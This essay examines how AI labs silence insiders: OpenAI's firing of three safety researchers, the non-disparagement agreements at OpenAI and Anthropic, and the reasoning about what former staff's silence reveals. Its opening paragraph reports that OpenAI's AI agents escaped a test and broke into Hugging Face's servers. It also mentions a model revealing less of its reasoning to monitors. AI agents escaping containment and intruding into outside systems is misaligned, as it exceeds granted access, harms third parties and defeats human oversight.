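People who still work at a lab can lose their jobs as well as their equity. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR do a limited investigation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October OpenAI fired them both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

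All three had publicly voiced concerns about OpenAI or AI more broadly. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's newest model, more powerful but also made it reveal less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing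 messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

Each of the researchers described a different reason for being fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt about keeping models' reasoning visible, but said he had removed company secrets from it and was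 authorised to talk to Greenblatt.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, she had needed the access for recruiting and later asked the company to remove it, but the company never did. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, reported this immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

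OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had mentioned, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

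The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that is losing trade secrets has to investigate, and disappearing messages to an outsider would worry almost any security team, though Korbak pointed out that such messages are a common precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and often kind. But the researchers invited it to send them its specific concerns in writing, and a private letter would not have exposed anyone. It would help to know whether OpenAI had disciplined other staff for using Signal, and exactly what it had authorised Balesni to discuss.

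Both accounts may be partly true. The three may have broken rules that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have been quicker to enforce those rules against people it found difficult. Critics recalled Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Within about a week, all three had publicly disputed their dismissals and published a joint letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Someone who had signed the old exit agreement could not have done this without risking their equity. In the letter, they asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and to set out clearly how staff may deal with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly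 agreed with their recommendations.

Clear rules may do more for the remaining staff than another promise of openness. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results but not model designs can speak freely about the results. If she knows only that OpenAI fired three colleagues after they talked to outsiders, her safest choice is to tell outsiders nothing. Anthropic announced a clear rule in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures.

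On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked what the three fired employees had shared, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

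The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees.

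Apollo has published some of its terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Because these restrictions are not secret, readers of the reports will know when something is missing.

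Apollo will still depend on what OpenAI's staff are willing to tell it. Wang worried that after the dismissals, employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

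## The public list of former OpenAI staff, and what silence shows

On 30 May 2024, a week after OpenAI said it would release former staff from the ban on criticism, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post was meant to show who might have signed the exit agreement and where those people now worked. Signers could not come forward without breaking their promise of secrecy, so the post listed every former employee who could be found, partly using data from the website AI Watch, and invited anyone free of the ban to say so in a comment or an email.

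### Who was on the list

The writers concluded that over 500 people might have signed. They based this figure on a list of former staff, not signatures. They called the list incomplete, so it may have missed some signers. It probably also included people who had never seen the agreement, since OpenAI did not offer it to everyone.

Only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. In a footnote, the writers counted seven who had publicly said they were not subject to the terms, for whatever reason. Four of those seven had apparently never signed: Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Hubinger and Gretchen Krueger. That leaves three who could have been released, not five. The writers edited the post as replies came in, which may explain the mismatch. On either count, fewer than 2% of the people on the list had publicly said they were free of the terms.

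The writers were most alarmed by former employees whose new jobs involved judging AI companies. In an early version of the post, they counted at least 12 people working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations. The senior people they named included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Others were Bilva Chandra at the US standards agency NIST, Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

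The writers didn't claim to know that any of these people had signed. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper guessed that OpenAI had released all of them, if they had ever been subject to the agreement. The writers had also listed Painter, Irving, Zwetsloot and Barnes, but removed them after learning that none of the four was still bound.

Garrett Baker, a forum user, set up a play-money prediction market on nine of these names. *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT* (Baker, 2024) let people bet on whether he would hear, at first, second or third hand, that each person was not bound. He explained that he used the negative because it is hard to get evidence about someone who is bound. By September he had settled three of the nine, for Irving, Barnes and Painter. Bettors gave Christiano a 70% chance and the rest about 60%. They gave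 Zwetsloot 60% even though the LessWrong post already recorded that he hadn't signed, so the odds shouldn't be taken very seriously.

Baker had trouble deciding whether Barnes counted as bound. He first thought she still had some obligations, then decided she was free because she seemed unworried about the legal consequences of criticising OpenAI, and then found that he had misread her comment. His inference from her lack of worry is questionable, because someone who doesn't expect a lawsuit may still feel that she should keep a promise. Barnes herself had mentioned her reputation for abiding by what she signs.

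### Borrowing an idea from internet companies

The post's title refers to warrant canaries. American intelligence agencies sometimes force telecommunications companies to hand over customers' data, for example with national security letters, and typically forbid them to tell anyone. In response, some companies stated on their websites that they had never received such an order. If one arrived, the company could delete the statement, and readers who noticed could guess why without being told. The name comes from the canaries that miners once took underground, which collapsed before the gas was strong enough to kill the miners.

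The usual legal argument for warrant canaries is that the US government can forbid speech much more easily than it can compel it, particularly when the speech is false. It can therefore order a company to keep quiet about a demand for data, but would struggle to order it to leave up a sentence that is no longer true. But one commenter noted that Australia had made it illegal in some cases to disclose information about "the existence or non-existence" of an order, which rules out canaries too.

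Another commenter, who stressed that they were not a lawyer, doubted that the same argument works for private contracts, because a contract can require people to say things. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to lie because it is against public policy or grossly unfair, but the commenter had found nothing that settled the point. A lab could also draft its next agreement with canaries in mind, perhaps by requiring signers to leave up any statement they had already made. Still, the commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI succeeding in a lawsuit against someone for not volunteering a lie.

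The LessWrong proposal also differed from a warrant canary, which readers check by seeing whether a statement has disappeared from a company's website. Most former OpenAI employees had not posted any statement before they signed, so they had nothing to take down. The proposal relied instead on announcements by other people. As a reply under the post explained, if OpenAI has released Bob and Joe but not Alice, and Bob and Joe both announce it, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous. Alice breaks no promise, because she does not have to do anything.

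### What ten silent insiders tell an outsider

People were trying to interpret the silence of former OpenAI staff before they knew about the exit agreement. William Saunders, who had worked on the team that Sutskever and Leike led, resigned in February 2024. He announced it on LessWrong and described some of his work, but did not say why he had left. When someone asked, he replied "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus*, and readers tried to work out what this implied. It could have meant that he was bound by an agreement, that his reasons were confidential, or that he didn't want an argument. In June he signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name.

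An example with invented numbers shows how much the meaning of silence depends on whether people like Saunders are free to speak. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's insiders have serious grounds for criticism. If they do, each insider who is free to speak has a 40% chance of criticising the lab. If they don't, nobody criticises it. Ten insiders leave, and none of them criticises the lab.

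If the outsider assumes that all ten are free to speak, their silence is very reassuring. Even with serious grounds, each would have had a 60% chance of keeping quiet, so the chance of all ten doing so is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. Without serious grounds, all ten would certainly keep quiet. The outsider began with even odds, so by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, she should now put the chance of serious grounds at 0.006 / (0.006 + 1), or about 0.6%.

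If all ten are bound, they would have been silent in any case. Their silence tells her nothing, and her estimate stays at 50%.

Now suppose she knows that secret bans are common, and that each of the ten has an 80% chance of being under one. If serious grounds exist, an insider could be silent because of a ban (0.8) or could be free to speak but keep quiet anyway (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). The probability of silence is then 0.92 for each insider and about 0.43 for all ten. Her estimate of the chance that serious grounds exist is 0.43 / 1.43, or about 30%.

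Finally, suppose the outsider learns which eight of the ten are bound. She can ignore those eight and consider only the two who are free. If there are serious grounds, the chance that both keep quiet is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so her estimate is 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%.

| What the outsider believes about the ten silent insiders | Her estimate that serious grounds for criticism exist |
|---|---|
| All ten are free | 0.6% |
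| Eight particular people are bound and two are free | 26% |
| Each has an 80% chance of being bound | 30% |
| All ten are bound | 50% |

The worst mistake by far is to assume that everyone is free to speak when most people are not. An outsider who makes it becomes almost certain that nothing is wrong, while one who knows about the restrictions still sees nearly a one in three chance of a serious problem. Most outsiders would have made this mistake about OpenAI before May 2024. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the public did not know the scope of the restrictions until Kokotajlo disclosed them.

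In this example, learning the names only moves the estimate from 30% to 26%. Most of the correction comes from learning that secret bans exist and are common, which Piper had already reported before anyone compiled a list. The names would matter more if the split differed from what the outsider expected. For example, if five of the ten were free, her estimate would fall to about 7%. The names also matter to someone deciding how far to trust one particular person, such as the evaluator who is about to test OpenAI's next model.

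The calculation assumes that whether one of the ten insiders is bound is unrelated to whether the others are, and that each free insider decides alone whether to speak. Neither assumption is realistic. OpenAI used a standard document, so people who left in the same year were more likely to be all bound or all free. In the extreme case, there is an 80% chance that all ten are bound and a 20% chance that all ten are free, and the outsider's estimate after their silence is about 44% rather than 30%.

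Insiders who are free to speak also watch each other. If ten of them would either all speak up or all stay silent, their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's, and the estimate falls only to 37.5% even if all ten are free. People also sometimes criticise a company without good grounds, but this mainly affects how seriously to take criticism rather than how to interpret silence.

A non-disparagement clause can also make criticism milder without stopping it, and readers would then mistake the mild version for the speaker's full opinion. One commenter thought Irving was obviously willing to disparage OpenAI, because he had written a critical thread on Twitter when its board tried to remove Altman in 2023. Another replied that it still mattered whether he had signed, since someone bound by a clause might be saying only what he thought he could get away with. Irving turned out not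 to have signed, but the general point seems right.

### How many free people have to speak up

The list could expose bound people only if most of the free ones spoke. In another invented example, 300 of 1,000 former employees are bound, and bound people never claim to be free. If 90% of the 700 free people post a statement, the other 70 stay silent along with the 300 who are bound. An outsider should then think a silent former employee is 81% likely to be bound (300 out of 370), up from 30% before checking the list. If only 30% of free people post a statement, 490 of them stay silent, and the likelihood is 38% (300 out of 790).

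The response to the LessWrong post was far weaker than that. If 30% of the 500 people were bound, seven replies would mean that about 2% of those free to speak did so. At that rate, Alice's silence would raise the probability that she is bound only from 30% to 30.4%, because nearly everyone else is silent too.

The low count is weak evidence for the writers' suspicion that OpenAI had not emailed everyone, because the count would be about as low if OpenAI had released nearly everyone and few of them had said so publicly. Piper, who believed OpenAI had released nearly everyone, found it "extremely unsurprising" that most people had made no public statement.

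Hilton suggested several reasons why people had kept quiet about their release. Besides the risk of retaliation, some were taking their time over what to say, and most didn't want to be publicly associated with a controversy. Many weren't inclined to criticise their old employer anyway, so they may not have thought their own situation was a big deal.

One participant in the discussion accepted that few ordinary employees would speak, but was surprised by the silence of people in policy and evaluation jobs, who had much more reason to clear up any doubt. This is a better argument than pointing to the low total, because silence is stronger evidence of a secret agreement in a group where nearly everyone free to speak would do so. But people in these jobs might have stayed silent even without such an agreement. Government officials often need permission to comment publicly on a company they oversee,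 and an official who answered one forum's question might expect many more.

### Why silence sometimes gives people away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who can prove the quality of his goods has to reveal it, even if it is poor. Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a score from 0 to 100, which the seller can show or hide but can't forge. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume that each car is average and pay what a car scoring 50 is worth. Every seller whose car scored above 50 will therefore show his certificate, and buyers will conclude that the remaining cars average only 25. Sellers with scores between 25 and 50 will then want to show theirs, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing his.

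The LessWrong post was in effect an attempt to start unravelling among former OpenAI staff. If readers had taken silence as a sign that someone was bound by an agreement, those who weren't bound would have said so to avoid suspicion, making the remaining silence look worse. But unravelling happens only when people lose little by disclosing and readers are suspicious of silence. For former employees, speaking up meant a real loss, and few lost anything by staying silent, since most employers and readers weren't asking whether they were bound.

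In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that unravelling also stops if buyers aren't sure the seller has anything to show. Suppose half the cars were never inspected, and buyers can't tell which. A seller with a bad certificate can hide it and pass for someone who never had one. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, sellers who score below about 41 keep quiet, and buyers pay for a score of about 41 whenever they see no certificate. The owner of a car that scored 10 therefore gets the price of a car that scored about 41, while the owner of a decent car that was never inspected gets a little less than it is worth.

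Before May 2024, OpenAI could stay silent about its exit terms without arousing suspicion, like the seller with a bad certificate. Most companies do not threaten vested equity to obtain a secret lifelong ban on criticism, so outsiders had no particular reason to think OpenAI had anything to reveal. Once people know such terms exist, they can ask every lab whether it uses them. A lab with nothing to hide can answer in a sentence, so people can reasonably think worse of one that declines.

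The theory fits former employees less well. Outsiders can't tell a signer with a serious complaint from someone who left without one, much as buyers can't tell a bad car from an uninspected one. But Dye's seller hides his certificate because he benefits from hiding it, whereas the signer may badly want to speak. Outsiders would normally interpret a person's silence by asking what she gains from it, which would mislead them here because the company is the one that gains.

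### Other reasons insiders stay quiet

Barnes agreed that labs should not use non-disparagement clauses. She wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly with more than a few people they trusted. In her experience, three other factors did more to cause this silence than the clauses did.

She put confidentiality agreements first because they already forbid any criticism that rests on what a person saw inside the company. This greatly limits the harm the ban on disparagement could do, but her argument probably understates the ban's effect a little. People who have worked at a lab can often explain, without revealing secrets, why a public fact is worrying when others would miss it.

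Her next point was the labs' informal power. A lab might be less keen to collaborate with a critic on research, or might enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against the critic. At worst, she wrote, it might fire the critic's colleagues or collaborators, make their lives harder, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct. Her own organisation, METR, needs access to the labs' models to do its work, so she was well placed to know about this pressure.

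Finally, many of these people want to be researchers or neutral experts rather than campaigners, and a lab does nothing to cause this. A scientist may think that constantly criticizing a lab in public would make people trust her results less, and she may well be right.

Barnes's argument fits the earlier example because all three forces lower the chance that a free insider speaks. Suppose that chance is 10% rather than 40%. If ten insiders are all free and all silent, the outsider's estimate is about 26%, the same as when eight of the ten were bound and the other two each had a 40% chance of speaking. So if Barnes is right, abolishing every ban on criticism would still leave outsiders unsure what silence means. But it would help, because with the same reluctance and an 80% chance that each insider is bound, the estimate is about 45%. There is also some evidence from outside AI that workers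 say more negative things about their employers when the law narrows their NDAs.

These pressures are at least easier to discuss than a secret contract. Barnes could describe all three in public, under her own name, so readers could allow for them. She could not have mentioned the exit agreement before OpenAI released her from it.

### Officials with a promise they can't disclose

Hilton objected to the writers' concern about people in policy and evaluation jobs. He argued that people who lead such work usually have an extra reason not to criticise AI companies in public, because they do not want to look partisan, and that the ban makes less difference if they would not have criticised OpenAI anyway. He would have been surprised if any of them felt very constrained in their official duties, and he pointed out that several of the jobs require people to give up or donate their equity in AI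 labs.

He later decided that this comment had been unbalanced. He wrote that it was "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely, especially with such aggressive tactics and without letting people disclose them. He also thought the agreement did more damage when the signer was more prominent and credible. But he still thought it was a mistake to treat disparagement as part of these people's jobs.

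Hilton is surely right that an official can write a fair evaluation without disparaging anyone, but the difficulty arises on the rare occasions when a fair evaluation is damning. One person replied that officials may usually do well to keep strong opinions about a company to themselves, but that when an official has to speak, it matters a great deal whether she has a personal incentive not to. Another said a signer might reasonably fear that some work would count as disparagement, such as an evaluation that made OpenAI look especially bad next to its competitors or a policy paper highly critical of its leaders' decisions.

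One commenter then called it a real breach of the public's trust for officials to have signed the agreement without disclosing it. Another thought this unfair without clear evidence that the agreement had affected someone's decisions, since many signers may have planned to ignore the clause or forgotten about it. The reply was that nobody could rely on an official's private intention to ignore a contract, and that outsiders would have great difficulty finding such evidence because they would see only that the official didn't criticise OpenAI.

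Another commenter described what the evidence might look like. An official in a position of trust has to make a judgement about OpenAI and says something bland. Later it emerges that she probably knew about something bad and left it out because of the ban, not because of ordinary confidentiality.

This is a reasonable standard for blaming someone, but hardly any case could meet it. If what she knew was secret, ordinary confidentiality would explain her silence just as well. If it was public, she could say she hadn't thought it important. Outsiders would also have to know that she had signed the agreement, which she has promised to hide.

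The public can have good reason not to rely on an official even when they have no grounds to blame her. Suppose Alice is an official who evaluates AI models, and she can truthfully swear that the agreement has never influenced her work. One of the commenters argued that reasonable people would still be unwise to believe her. They can't check, and someone whom the agreement *had* influenced might swear the same thing. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. If Alice says that she owns OpenAI equity, readers can take that into account when she praises the company's safety work. But if she also promised not to criticise OpenAI so that she could keep the equity, readers would want to know that too, and the agreement forbids her to tell them.

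This seems to me the strongest argument in the discussion, because it holds even if Hilton was right that the agreement had little effect on people's work. If Alice's employer knew she was banned from criticizing OpenAI, it could keep her away from evaluations of the company or have a colleague check her conclusions. Nobody can take these precautions if the ban is secret, and once people learn that such bans exist, they have some reason to doubt every former employee, including those who never signed.

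The exit agreement let signers give information to government agencies. An official who had signed it might therefore have been able to tell her agency about it, though she would have wanted a lawyer's opinion first. The exception would not have covered a signer who told a private employer, such as the evaluator Apollo.

The commenter who thought it unfair to accuse individuals suggested requiring people who enter independent leadership roles to declare any conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. The commenter also wanted a consistent policy on selling equity, but conceded that compulsory sales create odd incentives too. A required declaration would work much better than an invitation on a forum, because when everyone appointed to a post has to answer, only someone bound by a secret agreement has a reason to refuse.

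### Dated statements and "underlined" ones

A person can also make a declaration before anyone asks. In 2024 some LessWrong users put standing statements on their profiles, which work more like true warrant canaries. In one version, the user states that as of June 2024 they have not signed any contract, and are not under any gag order, whose existence they cannot mention. They also commit to updating the statement at least once a year. Without a date, readers could not tell whether the statement was current. If the writer later signs a secret agreement, they can take the statement down or let it lapse.

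Someone who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement could arguably have made that statement truthfully, because the agreement, read literally, required signers to keep only its terms secret, not its existence. O'Keefe's statement that he was under no non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI is better, since it denies the restriction itself. One person who replied to the LessWrong post said they had never been under any non-disparagement agreement, but did have a more ordinary, time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company. A statement like this is more informative because it also gives the restrictions that do apply.

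A lapsed statement is weak evidence that someone has signed a secret agreement, because people also forget to update their statements. Suppose that in a given year 5% of people with such statements sign a secret agreement and let the statement lapse, and that 20% of the others forget to update theirs. Then only about one in five lapsed statements belongs to someone who has signed. A reader could write to the person and ask, but someone under a secret agreement would have to avoid the question, and someone who hasn't signed might be too busy to reply.

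Standing statements also show only whether a person can speak, not what she would say. The "underlined statements" that Barnes recommended address this, because a lab's employees could anonymously attach caveats to them. Christiano, one of the officials named in the LessWrong post, had described the idea on his blog in February 2018. Barnes thought it would especially suit responsible scaling policies, in which labs set out the safeguards they will have in place before they build or release more capable models.

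If the system worked well and none of the hundreds of employees who could safely contradict a claim did so, the claim would probably not be badly wrong. The silence of ten insiders who were free to speak was reassuring for the same reason. But silence is informative only if employees believe the channel is anonymous. If they suspect that the lab can trace a caveat to its author, few will write one, and outsiders will again mistake silence caused by fear for agreement.

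Anonymity is hardest to provide where it matters most. If only three people know whether a safeguard exists, a caveat about it points to those three, however good the software is. The lab would also need a way to handle false or malicious caveats, but if it can delete them itself, readers won't know what it has deleted. An outside body could run the system, but it would need enough access to tell a false caveat from a true but embarrassing one. The lab would still choose which claims to underline, and could word them too vaguely for any employee to contradict.

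## Anthropic's concealed severance clauses

When Piper reported on OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024, people outside Anthropic had little reason to suspect it of anything similar. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic as a more safety-minded rival, and no former Anthropic employee had publicly described a secret ban on criticism, but some had promised not to disclose one.

Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements covered by non-disclosure agreements. He said he was confident of this from private information, and declined to answer questions about his sources. He explained that this meant Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to say anything bad about it or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity,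 but thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad".

### Honest denials from people who had not seen the paperwork

Some of Anthropic's staff were surprised. One full-time employee wrote that he had read his contract carefully before signing it and again a few days before replying, and was pretty sure it contained nothing like this. Another wrote that they were under no such agreement and would refuse to sign one.

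There is no reason to doubt either of them, but their answer is hardly evidence of whether Anthropic used these clauses. Someone who has never been through the company's severance process would give the same answer in both cases. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's current employees could have said the same, because they would not see the ban until they left.

Staff outside the United States were a partial exception. Anthropic soon disclosed that some of its employment contracts abroad had also banned criticism, and employees who had signed one could find the ban by rereading their contract. A denial from an employee in London might therefore have been better evidence than the same denial from an employee in San Francisco.

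A former employee who had left in June 2023 also said that they were not under any such agreement. A reader replied that Daniel Kokotajlo was not under one either, but only because he had refused to sign OpenAI's. The former employee then clarified that Anthropic had never offered them one. This is better evidence, since they had left the company, but it mainly shows that Anthropic did not ask everyone to sign one. This person had presumably resigned, and so received no severance offer.

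Suppose 100 people leave a company. Eighty resign without severance, while the other 20 take it and sign a secret ban on criticism. If someone asks all 100 whether they signed such a ban, the 80 can truthfully say no, and the 20 have to avoid the question. The only answers are therefore honest denials, even though a fifth of the group signed. Adding denials from current employees makes the evidence look stronger without improving it.

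### Anthropic's reply, and the word "unclear"

By 4 July, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had replied from a new account on the forum. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He said the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

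Habryka called this last remark "a straightforward lie", as far as he could tell. He was very confident that at least one employee's agreement had clearly forbidden any mention of the ban. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter a month earlier, then confirmed that he had signed a concealed clause when he left Anthropic, and said it was very explicit. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

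The text Nanda later published supports Habryka on the facts. It clearly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Most readers would have taken McCandlish to mean that Anthropic had never plainly forbidden disclosure, which was false. But he had said only that *some* agreements were unclear, which could be literally true if others were worded differently. For example, a severance template that another commenter posted kept only the agreement's "terms and contents" secret, so a signer might reasonably wonder whether she could admit to having signed it. The public evidence doesn't settle whether McCandlish meant to mislead readers.

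In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, regardless of any earlier non-disclosure term. Habryka asked him to confirm that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements, but got no answer. The second comment more or less concedes that it had, since Anthropic would not have needed to lift a secrecy term it had never used.

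The first comment also left the ban on criticism partly in place. Nanda asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce old agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. He wrote that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees for this promise, surely it should also release the people who had already made it. Anthropic then released him from his whole agreement, but he noted that its position on everyone else remained unclear.

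### What Nanda signed

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. His separation agreement included a cash payment, and he had no equity for the company to threaten. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, whereas the clause in OpenAI's standard release was not mutual. He could still make protected disclosures under British law, report crimes and regulatory breaches, and take part in investigations.

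The secrecy clause went further than OpenAI's. Nanda had to hide the existence of his agreement and the circumstances that led to it, as well as its terms, so he could not have told even a friend that he had signed something when he left.

Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate for him, and was willing to pay for one he chose himself. Nanda thought this was generous and unusual, though it may have been less unusual than he believed, because British law generally requires employees to take independent advice before they sign away employment claims, and employers often pay for it. Still, he had far more help than the OpenAI employees who had to ask for extra time to find a lawyer.

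With the lawyer's help, he changed other parts of the agreement, but he did not object to the concealed ban. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered turning down the money. He was not sure whether he would make the same choice again. A good lawyer can explain what a clause means, but it's hard to know when signing what you will want to say two years later.

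Once free to criticize Anthropic, Nanda had little to say against it and revealed no scandal. He was broadly a fan and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that Anthropic seemed willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen competition between labs, and had not explained its position clearly enough in public.

The agreement still affected how well other people could judge his views. Nanda had recommended that several friends accept safety jobs at Anthropic, and probably gave at least some of this advice while he was bound. He evidently meant it, since he repeated it after his release. But a friend deciding whether to take the job would have wanted to know that he had promised not to criticise the company, and he was not allowed to mention it. When he signed the Right to Warn letter, which called for an end to bans on criticism, he similarly could not tell readers that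 he was under such a ban or offer his own case as an example.

### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI's standard release | Anthropic's severance terms |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee received | She kept equity she had already earned | New money, in Nanda's case a cash payment |
| Who had to sign | Departing staff in general, with some exceptions | People who took severance, by default; some staff abroad had a ban in their employment contracts |
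| Who promised not to criticise | The employee | Both sides, in Nanda's agreement |
| What the employee had to hide | The terms | The terms, existence and background, in Nanda's agreement |
| Time and advice | Seven days; the company resisted requests for more | The company paid for Nanda's lawyer and accepted some changes |
| Response once the terms were public | Released most people from the ban, but some remained bound to secrecy | Lifted the secrecy for everyone, but promised not to enforce the ban only for safety concerns |

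The biggest difference for the employee is that refusing Anthropic's terms meant giving up only the severance money, as it did for the Michigan hospital's workers, and not equity she had already earned. That makes the choice much easier to call free, although someone who has just lost her job may need the money badly.

Whether a company buys a former employee's silence or extracts it with a threat matters less to outsiders, who have the same trouble interpreting it either way. A threat does more damage mainly because it gets more people to sign. Anthropic's practice was probably less harmful in that respect, because it affected a smaller share of the people who left. Habryka questioned McCandlish's description of these as "narrow cases", since the clause was in every severance agreement by default. Others answered that companies usually offer severance agreements only to people they fire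 or lay off. Someone asked whether Anthropic also offered them to people who resigned, but McCandlish didn't reply, and nobody has published the number of people who signed.

Non-disparagement clauses can hide a lot even when they bind few people, if those people are the most likely to speak. Suppose ten people leave a lab, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that they have serious grounds for criticism. If they do, each of the eight who resigned on good terms has a 5% chance of speaking up, and each of the two the lab dismissed has a 40% chance. If they don't, everyone stays silent. When all ten are free to speak and none does, the outsider's estimate falls to about 19%. If the two dismissed employees have signed a ban, the estimate falls only to about 40%, so binding a fifth of the group removes most of the reassurance.

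An employer could fairly argue that outsiders lose less than this calculation suggests, because the people it has dismissed are also the most likely to criticise it without good grounds. That gives readers a reason to treat such criticism with caution, but they have to hear it to do so.

The two companies also made opposite mistakes when they backed down. OpenAI freed people to criticise it, but some of them could not say that they had been under a ban. Anthropic let people disclose the ban, but did not clearly free them to complain about anything except safety. Anthropic's change is more useful to outsiders, who can make allowances for a restriction once they know about it. A former employee who wants to complain about how her manager treated her, for example, gains more from OpenAI's.

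Anthropic started to change its agreements before anyone publicly accused it, which counts in its favour. But it started two weeks after the reports about OpenAI, and told the public only a month later, after Habryka's post. One commenter asked why it had not spoken up when the OpenAI story broke. Another thought the delay understandable, because legal changes take time and far less was at stake than at OpenAI. That is a fair defence of the time it took to rewrite the contracts. But McCandlish needed only one sentence to tell people who had already signed that they could disclose that they had, and the defence doesn't explain why Anthropic waited to do that.

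He also announced this in a LessWrong comment and invited anyone with concerns to email the company. Former employees who never read the forum could easily have missed it, and he did not mention any plan to contact them. OpenAI had at least emailed former employees, though it missed some.

### Whether a standard contract is an excuse

A start-up founder defended Anthropic in the same discussion. He had received severance letter templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. So did the top three search results for such templates. When he asked Claude, it estimated that 70–80% of start-ups used a similar non-disparagement clause. Claude's estimate is weak evidence, but the templates suggest that the terms are common.

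He thought companies had understandable reasons for using them, such as the difficulty of answering a dismissed employee in public, since fully explaining why she lost her job might create legal risk or reveal confidential information about her colleagues. He also thought an employee who cared could probably have negotiated, as a very minor point, an exception to the confidentiality clause that let her disclose the ban.

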